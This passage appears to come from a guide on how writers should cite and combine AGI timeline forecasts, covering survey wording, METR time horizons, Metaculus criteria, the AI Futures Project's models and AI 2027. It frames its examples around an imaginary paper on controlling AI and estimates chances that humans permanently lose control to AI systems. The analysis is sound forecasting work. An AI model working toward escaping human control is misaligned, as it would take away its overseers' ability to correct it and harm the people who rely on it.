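| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a date 20 years away. Those asked for its probability by given years reached 50% only at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the estimates were 17 and 34 years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate answers, so they weighted both equally and got 2047. Asking in only one way would have made the date seven years earlier or ten years later, even with the researchers' opinions unchanged.

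The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 2116, and in the latest round it is 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. Besides the possible confusion with adoption, the questions differed in two ways. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and they named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science.

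That last difference cannot explain much of the gap. On the curves in Adamczewski, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. If disruption alone accounted for this, researchers would have to expect a 60% chance that some disaster prevents full automation before 2051, and very few people are that pessimistic.

How the wording affects the imaginary paper depends on which question its author cites. The HLMI answers support at least a 10% chance by 2035 under either wording. Researchers asked for years put the 10% point five years away, in 2028, and those asked for probabilities gave 10% within ten years. The FAOL answers don't support that claim, since the median respondent gave a 0% chance within ten years and only 2% within twenty. An honest author would report both and argue that the HLMI question is closer to the paper's subject. That argument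 is reasonable, because AI could outperform scientists without replacing surgeons.

Writers mostly quote only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for full automation. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

Both milestones are also very demanding. A system that does every task better than people also matches them across most cognitive work, so AGI cannot come later than HLMI. Anyone who accepts a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 must therefore accept at least a 50% chance of AGI by then. But a late date for FAOL, such as 2098, is no evidence that AGI is far away, because an AI like Clerk could exist decades before full automation.

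### Turning many answers into one year

The answers vary so much that the way of combining them matters. Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is about 33% and the median is 5%. The median reflects that three of the five consider AGI by 2040 very unlikely. But it would be the same if the last two had said 6%, so it doesn't show how much the researchers disagree.

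Grace and colleagues take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very little confidence that it is better. In the 2023 data, the mean is higher than the median for the early years because a minority of researchers are nearly certain of an early date. For later years, the mean is lower because a minority think full automation is almost impossible. Answers about FAOL by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%.

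Averaging the years that respondents named, instead of the probabilities, gives a useless result because respondents could enter any number and some entered enormous ones. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of nearly the same question. His combined figures are 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The usual HLMI curve, from the same survey, reaches 20% in 2031. For an argument about urgency, this 17-year difference matters more than the difference in the 50% year.

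The gamma curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's three answers can match only two of them exactly. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski tried more flexible curves, though, the combined result barely changed, so a critic of the survey would do better to focus on the wording and the averaging.

Published graphs can also make researchers look more united than they are. The narrow band around the average in these surveys shows how precisely the team measured the average, not the range of opinion, and it shrinks as more people answer. On the pooled question, the middle half of researchers gave chances between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048. Because opinions vary this much, Adamczewski advises writers to give two points on the curve instead of only the year when the chance reaches 50%.

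### Undisrupted science

Everyone who answered the HLMI question did so on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Müller and Bostrom used the same condition. The abstract of the 2023 survey includes it, but it tends to disappear when other people quote the result. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, report "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047" and don't mention the condition in that sentence. (Nor is 2047 quite a median estimate. It is the year in which the average of all the fitted curves reaches 50%.)

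Without the condition, the probability should normally be lower. Suppose a reader sees a 20% chance of a major disruption before 2047, such as a world war, and thinks that HLMI would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by that year. Her plain forecast is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%.

This is a small correction. For someone who sees a 50% chance of disruption it would be 35%, which is no longer small.

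The wording also leaves respondents to decide what counts as a disruption. A war that stopped the production of computer chips would surely count. A treaty that halted the development of advanced AI is a less clear case, because it would slow one branch of research on purpose, and some people would not call that negative. Chan and colleagues' intelligence explosion would also disrupt science, but by speeding it up.

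Many risk arguments can use a forecast that assumes business as usual, as long as the writer keeps that condition. Someone arguing for a treaty, for example, wants to know what will happen *without* one. It would be a mistake to later use the same figure as an unconditional prediction, such as to tell pension funds when people will stop working.

### An 80% chance and a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year for that agreement is 2050. Together, these forecasts imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), as the first section explained.

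The unconditional 50% date is therefore later than 2050. It is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. The panel's conditional probabilities are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between them, so the date is around 2057. The superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% probability, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional probability by 2047 is about 40%.

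These results are rough, because the 80% and the 2050 may not come from the same person. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the panel's:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Cleo | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own figures is 27%. Multiplying medians can also give too low a number. If Ada had answered 100% and 50%, Ben 80% and 80%, and Cleo 50% and 30%, the medians of their answers would be unchanged, but the median product would be 50%. The right method is to multiply each person's answers and then take the median, which requires the individual answers. Anyone who has only the published medians should write "about 40%" and say how they got it.

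The experts were also forecasting when a panel would agree that AGI exists, not when AGI would arrive. Panelists might keep arguing for years after a system meets the definition, or declare AGI too soon. The definition also varies within the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. A footnote requires AI to beat the *top* human performance on most non-physical work, while the main text requires it to beat only the 90th-percentile professional.

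Forecasts about what a panel will say are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, originally presented one result as the probability that AI would progress rapidly. The average expert had instead predicted that 23% *of panelists* would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute changed the wording after criticism. The two statements are very different, because someone who is certain that exactly 23% will choose that scenario thinks there is no chance that most will.

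The panel's short-term forecasts can already be checked. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert needs. When the latest round opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the round was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the increase expected by December. This is a reason to suspect that the median expert underestimates the pace of progress, though one benchmark cannot show that 2050 is too late for AGI.

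### A poll in which some say AGI already exists

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% of respondents think AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% think it is impossible.

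In total, 66% of these researchers think that AGI exists or will exist within five years. Each person picked one answer, and somebody who picked "three to five years" may have been almost certain or barely leaning that way, so the result does not mean that they see a 66% chance of it. The sample is also small, with only 23 people making up the 22.3% who say AGI exists, and chance alone could easily move that share by eight percentage points in either direction.

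Other answers suggest that some respondents had not thought the matter through. A majority, 52.4%, say that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% say that it is here or less than five years away, so at least 18% must believe both. Someone who expects AGI in the next five years can hold both beliefs, but only if they are confident that somebody will make the breakthrough in time.

Different definitions of AGI probably explain much of the gap between the Cybernews poll and the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050. A chatbot can plausibly do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-educated person, but outperforming nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation is much harder. The poll is therefore fair evidence that some researchers already apply the word AGI to today's systems, but poor evidence about systems that could take power from humans.

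Writers who collect dates from several surveys often overlook such differences. For example, the sentence "Expert surveys put AGI at 2040, 2042, 2047 or 2050" combines real results that aren't directly comparable, which makes experts appear to agree within a decade. The 2040 date comes from 2012–13 and is about AI that matches a typical human in most professions. The 2042 and 2047 dates are about machines that beat humans at everything, and they aren't independent because they come from the same series. The 2050 date depends on most of a panel agreeing before 2100. The sentence also omits 2098. The researchers surveyed in 2012–13 would presumably have given a date later than 2040 if they had answered the stricter HLMI question, so the similar dates hide a change of opinion.

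### Surveys about harm

Some surveys ask directly how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and the wording of the question determines whether a writer still needs a timeline. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then to judge its long-run effect on humanity. The median conditional probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%. They also asked separately how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without asking respondents to assume HLMI. The median was again 5%, and Portfolio gives 10% for the latest round. Answers to the second question already include each respondent's doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive, so anyone who multiplies them by the chance of AGI counts those doubts twice.

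Answers about such rare events are even more sensitive to wording than answers about dates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers.

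A recent study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland leaves out AGI altogether. According to GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 categories of risk, including cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. If current trends continue, the experts consider 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad. With cost-effective countermeasures, the number falls to five.

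The Australian trade publication IDM gives 2030 as the deadline in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article about an expert survey. The researchers ran the survey in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

Someone arguing that governments should act on AI before 2030 can use this study without assuming an AGI timeline, because the experts were judging harm from AI of any kind. But the catastrophes are much smaller than those in most arguments about AGI, such as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A financial crash that cost $100 billion would count. The 18 risks also can't be combined as if they were independent, which would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely if each had exactly a 10% chance. The researchers warn against this because the categories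 overlap, and a single cyberattack could belong to several.

### Before citing a survey

A few questions catch most of the mistakes described above.

- What exactly were respondents forecasting? If it was HLMI, FAOL or a vote by a panel, how does that relate to the systems in the argument?
- What did they have to assume? Look for undisrupted science, for "if AGI arrives at all", and for "assume HLMI will exist".
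- Who received an invitation, how many answered, and in which month? The newest results may describe opinions that are almost two years old.
- Did the surveyors ask the same thing in another way, and was the answer very different?
- Is the figure a probability, a median year or a share of respondents?
- How far apart were the individual answers?

Here is a typical sentence that fails several of them:

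> Experts predict that AGI will arrive by 2047.

The 2023 survey was about HLMI, and 2047 is the year in which its chance reaches 50%, so the researchers considered it just as likely not to exist by then. The sentence also hides the assumption about science and the much later answer about occupations. A version that keeps all of this is longer:

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming no major disruption to science, their average forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Among researchers who considered every occupation instead of every task, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

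## Supporting the premise with forecasts, trends and developers' statements

Survey respondents estimate directly when machines will be able to do all human work. Most other evidence about timelines measures something else, such as the length of programming tasks AI can finish or how much companies spend on chips. Turning such a measurement into a date for AGI requires further assumptions, and anyone who cites the date relies on them.

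### Metaculus and its tests

Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast, combines the forecasts, and scores people when the outcome is clear. Scoring requires an unambiguous answer, so each question about AGI has resolution criteria, the exact conditions that settle it. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, solve at least 90% of a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, match the top quarter of students in the maths part of the SAT (an American school exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder to meet and include a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores in knowledge and programming, and a robot that can put together a model car.

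In late July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the harder question. The date for weakly general AI had moved later during 2025 and 2026, even though AI was getting much better at programming and mathematics. This may be because of the criteria. AI companies have little reason to train a system on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a forecaster can be impressed by new systems and still doubt that anyone will soon test one on all the criteria.

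Sarma and colleagues suspect the opposite bias, that forecasting platforms tend to give earlier dates than surveys because their questions need narrow targets, which are easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. They also note that Metaculus has a good record on short-term, well-defined questions, though this doesn't guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event years away. A writer who cites Metaculus therefore has to argue separately for whether the relevant kind of AI will arrive before or after a system passes the tests, and by how long.

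### METR's time horizons

Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people as they complete a large set of tasks, mainly in software. AI systems attempt the same tasks and succeed less often on the longer ones. METR fits a curve to each system's results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours.

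The horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, and growth may since have sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If the doubling time stays the same, the wait until AI reaches a target is

doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

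In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested the model, the formula gives these dates:

| Target horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |

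None of these is a date for AGI, because nobody knows what time horizon AGI would require. A system could also complete year-long programming projects and still be useless at negotiating or teaching.

Errors in today's figure affect the forecast date less than the choice of target does. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a four-month doubling time, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves the date by about five months.

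A steady doubling time is harder to justify. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than 2-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Fast progress on tasks of up to 30 minutes may not continue at the same rate on longer ones.

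METR also warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If a system completes nearly all the longest tasks, its true horizon could be 20 hours or 200. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but AI was weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

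Everyday work inside AI companies seems harder for AI than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their staff's use of AI. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam finds that AI has an 80% success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

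Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist might be up to ten times quicker. Exponential growth at the faster rate would also close the gap in about 20 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. But this estimate assumes AI improves as quickly at real work as on benchmarks, and Naam argues that the gap is widening.

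The pace could also increase if AI speeds up AI research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain.

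Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause of the acceleration. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

### Models that produce a date

Forecasting models make such assumptions explicit. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AI would need to match the human brain, and when it would be available. Her median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues point out that modest changes to the assumptions about the brain can move that date by decades.

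The AI Futures Project, a research group whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates the date from METR's time horizons, from the leading AI company's revenue, and from "coding uplift" (how much AI speeds up the company's engineers). The forecasters trust uplift most because the uplift needed for Automated Coder is clearer than the time horizon needed.

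An uplift of 2 means engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it. The simplest version of the model assumes uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the added part doubles every 5 months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for Automated Coder.

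The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value and his other estimates unchanged, the model requires nearly nine doublings and gives a date in spring 2030.

The AI Futures Project forecasts AGI separately from Automated Coder, and uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All its dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down would need to move them later.

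The forecasters don't fully trust their own model either. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, it gives a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thinks this is overconfident, partly because of problems nobody has thought of, so he lowers the figures to 60% and 80%.

### Developers' statements

The heads of AI companies know about unreleased systems that outsiders cannot examine, so their views on timelines are some evidence. But many of the dates they mention aren't forecasts. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an "internal goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and he added that the company might fail. A company can sensibly set a goal it has only a small chance of reaching.

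Other statements give the earliest plausible date. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". That would be true even if he thought 2035 much more likely. In March 2025, however, Anthropic made a forecast that events can prove wrong. It told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

AI companies also benefit when investors and recruits expect AGI soon. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing most are often those making the boldest claims, so their spending isn't independent confirmation that they mean what they say. Some may invest only because falling behind a successful competitor would be disastrous.

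### RAND's ratings and the record of old predictions

Sarma and colleagues rate how robust six kinds of evidence are:

| Evidence | Rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power alone doesn't produce capable AI |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong, as in a bubble |
| Shift of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are a biased sample |
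| Scaling laws (regular gains from more computing power and data) | Medium | The pattern may break when methods or tests change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how well it predicts a date. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and a writer can rely on that trend. But to conclude "AGI by 2035" from it, the writer also needs one of the forecasting models above, whose dates get the lowest rating.

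The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous. Surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved the same way, but the people behind them read the same news. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

Nobody can yet have been right about when AGI would arrive, because it hasn't. The closest substitute for a track record is the set of 95 old predictions that Shah and colleagues cite. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, took them from a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s and reduced each one to a single year. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

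Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look the same as everyone else's, comes from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they apparently misread a column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert *authority*, not whether an expert had made it, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

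Shah and colleagues repeat the finding without the correction, as do Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the RAND study, but its authors checked the citations, and the cited paper does contain the claim. The record of old predictions therefore doesn't show that experts are no better than laypeople at predicting AGI, but it doesn't show that they are accurate either.

Armstrong later sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but a writer can probably get an earlier date by asking AGI researchers than by asking almost anyone else.

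AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that when predictions differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, but together they may still be informative. This is a good reason to cite a range of predictions.

### Building a range

Scott Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the first section, shows that a clear range can be stated briefly. It consists of a definition of AGI and three probabilities: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also explains why he might be wrong. For example, AI could speed up its own development, or a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow it more than he expects.

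A writer without a forecast of her own can build a range from other people's. She should first choose one definition, such as Alexander's (AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs), and then collect forecasts that use it or something close. This rules out the dates for Metaculus's tests and for Automated Coder. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a somewhat stricter definition than Alexander's, but it is close enough to include.

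She then has to check whether her sources are independent. Alexander co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, mostly defers to the group's current timelines, and bases his argument partly on METR's graph, which the group also uses. If she treated Alexander, the AI Futures Project and METR as three independent sources, she would count much of the same evidence three times.

Agreement between forecasting methods can mislead. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his estimates from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and his group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

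To combine two forecasts, she can average their probabilities for the same year. With equal weights for Alexander and the panel, and straight lines between the published points, she gets:

| By the end of | Alexander | Panel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 61% | 20% | 41% |
| 2045 | 75% | 31% | 53% |

The average reaches 50% in about 2043. It passes 10% by the end of 2027, because Alexander's 25% alone contributes 12.5 percentage points. It doesn't reach 90% this century. The panel gives a 20% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2100, so the average could reach 90% by then only if Alexander were certain that it would arrive. The accurate entry for 90% is therefore "after 2100 or never" rather than a guess such as 2090.

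The weights are a matter of judgement, and they make a big difference. With three-quarters of the weight on Alexander, the 50% date is about 2039. With three-quarters on the panel, it is in the early 2050s. A writer who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting the weights, which is why she has to publish them:

We define AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. As of 1 December 2026, we estimate that the chance of AGI arriving is more than 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2043 and less than 90% by 2100. We give equal weight to Scott Alexander's forecast and to an expert panel from spring 2026. If we gave the panel three-quarters of the weight, the 50% date would be in the early 2050s.

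If an argument is about a different milestone from the forecast, the writer has to add the time between them. The imaginary paper about controlling AI needs a 10% chance by 2035 of AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Alexander also gives a 50% chance that it will take less than four years to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. If that chance doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his figures imply at least a 25% × 50% = 12.5% chance of such AI by the end of 2031. This is enough for the paper if its readers accept Alexander's numbers.

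### Revising a range

A forecast range goes out of date as time passes. If 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander learns nothing else, he has to drop the 25% he gave to dates up to 2027 and scale up the remaining 75% to make 100%. His chance of AGI by 2034 then falls from 50% to 33% (25 ÷ 75), his 50% date moves from 2034 to about 2039, and his chance of "after 2045 or never" rises from 25% to 33%. In reality he will also have seen a year of AI progress, which could easily outweigh these changes, but the old percentages still shouldn't be quoted in 2028 as his current forecast.

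Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In late 2025 he and his colleagues pushed their dates back. The Irish Examiner reported that they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for Automated Coder was late 2029. About three months later he moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group again shortened its timelines slightly.

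A forecaster who responds to evidence should sometimes move his forecast later and sometimes earlier, though critics can easily make such changes look like indecision. If he already knows he will move it earlier next year, he should move it now. Whether he explains the change matters more. The first reason in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is a switch to a newer version of METR's measurements, so some of the move may have come from better measurement rather than faster progress.

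New evidence can widen the range of dates in an AGI forecast. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that its uncertainty should shrink on average as data comes in, but may grow if AGI starts to look further away, because the possible dates then spread over more years.

### *AI 2027* and missed dates

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared it with events and concluded that they were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, 20 months in the scenario become about 27. The group calculates that Automated Coder would then arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the pace is nearer 60%.

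Some of the scenario's details held up well. It put Chinese AI about six months behind the best American models, and the group now measures a gap of about four months, though it suspects the true gap is larger. But China hasn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026, and the leading American companies are less secure against attackers than the scenario's fictional company. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which rose much less than predicted, at least in the survey the group uses.

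The group graded its own work and left out some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Other people get very different results with other measures. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers reality several months ahead of the scenario, citing METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. All three could be right about what they measured, so a writer who says that *AI 2027* is on track, or that it has failed, should name the measure.

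If 2027 ends without AGI, how much that counts against a forecaster will depend on the probability they gave. A forecaster who gave AGI by 2027 a 90% chance left 10% for this outcome, while Alexander left 75%. The outcome would therefore favour Alexander's forecast over the other by 7.5 to 1, and it would hardly count against him, since he expected it.

A scenario's title isn't a forecast. Kokotajlo has said that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published *AI 2027*. This is a fair defence, but only for forecasters who published their probabilities beforehand. A method also loses credibility if its dates for AGI keep passing without AGI, or if its predictions keep coming true years early, even if each miss is excusable.

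A missed date is not evidence that AGI is impossible or would be safe, and it does not refute a conditional argument. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036, an argument that its arrival by 2035 would be disastrous may still have been good, but it no longer applies.

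## Wording a conditional argument

A conditional argument lets a writer discuss what AGI would do without defending a date for its arrival, but readers can judge it only if it is precise. "If AGI comes soon, it will probably be a disaster" is too vague, because one person could agree with it expecting AI to help terrorists start a plague in 2029, and another expecting mass unemployment in 2045.

### The parts of a complete conditional

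A complete conditional specifies the AI system, when it arrives, the background conditions, the harm, the time by which the harm would occur, and the probability. The sentence about disaster specifies none of these precisely enough to use, but its writer can add them one at a time.

The writer should start by replacing "AGI" with a more exact term. Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, suggests several narrower milestones and pairs each with a possible consequence. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans could lead to massive job loss. The right milestone therefore depends on the harm she has in mind. In the imaginary paper about controlling AI, she means systems that outperform the best human scientists.

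A conditional argument replaces "soon" with a range of years, such as "between 2027 and 2035". The first year matters little here, because AGI does not exist yet, but it matters for later periods. "Between 2036 and 2045" is a different supposition from "by 2045", which includes arrival in 2028.

She replaces "disaster" with the claim that humans will permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. She sets the time limit as "within ten years of its arrival" rather than as a calendar year, because a deadline of 2045 would give systems built in 2027 eighteen years to do harm and systems built in 2035 only ten.

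"Probably" might mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. When the author thinks about it, her own estimate turns out to be 20%, so "probably" was the wrong word all along. She now has:

> If, between 2027 and 2035, companies first build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, there is a 20% chance that humans will permanently lose control of their future to AI systems within ten years of its arrival.

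Background conditions are harder because there are endlessly many of them. For each one, the author can either fix it in the "if" clause or average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that, if such AI arrives in this period, a treaty will already require strict safety tests. She puts the chance of losing control at 5% with the treaty and 30% without it. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. Both "20%" and "30% without a treaty" describe her view accurately, but she needs the second figure to argue for the treaty, and readers who see only "20%" can't tell whether it already allows for government action.

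She should also fix how much effort companies put into safety, and how fast takeoff is. A phrase like "slow takeoff" needs a starting point and an end point. Tom Davidson's main measure in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could automate all of them. The full version reads:

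> Suppose companies first build AI between 2027 and 2035 that outperforms the best human scientists. Suppose also that no treaty requires safety tests, that companies spend the same share of their research budgets on safety as in 2026, and that AI takes at least three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Then there is a 25% chance that humans will permanently lose control of their future to AI systems within ten years of AI first outperforming the best scientists.

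The probability is now 25% because the 30% also covered fast takeoffs, which she considers more dangerous. Every new condition can change the estimate, so she has to reconsider it each time she adds one.

A writer can also add too many conditions. "If a company builds a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone, and nobody can stop it, everyone will die" is almost certainly true, but everything people dispute is now in the "if" clause. An opponent can accept the sentence and still see no reason to worry.

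### Conditional probability and "not A, or B"

The 25% is a conditional probability. People sometimes confuse it with the probability that an "if–then" sentence is true, which is very different under one common reading of such sentences.

Let A be the arrival of AGI by 2035, with a probability of 10%, and let B be a catastrophe, with a probability of 20% given A. Out of 100 equally likely futures, we should then expect:

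| Future | Number | Is "not A, or B" true? |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2035 | 90 | Yes |
| AGI by 2035, then catastrophe | 2 | Yes |
| AGI by 2035, no catastrophe | 8 | No |

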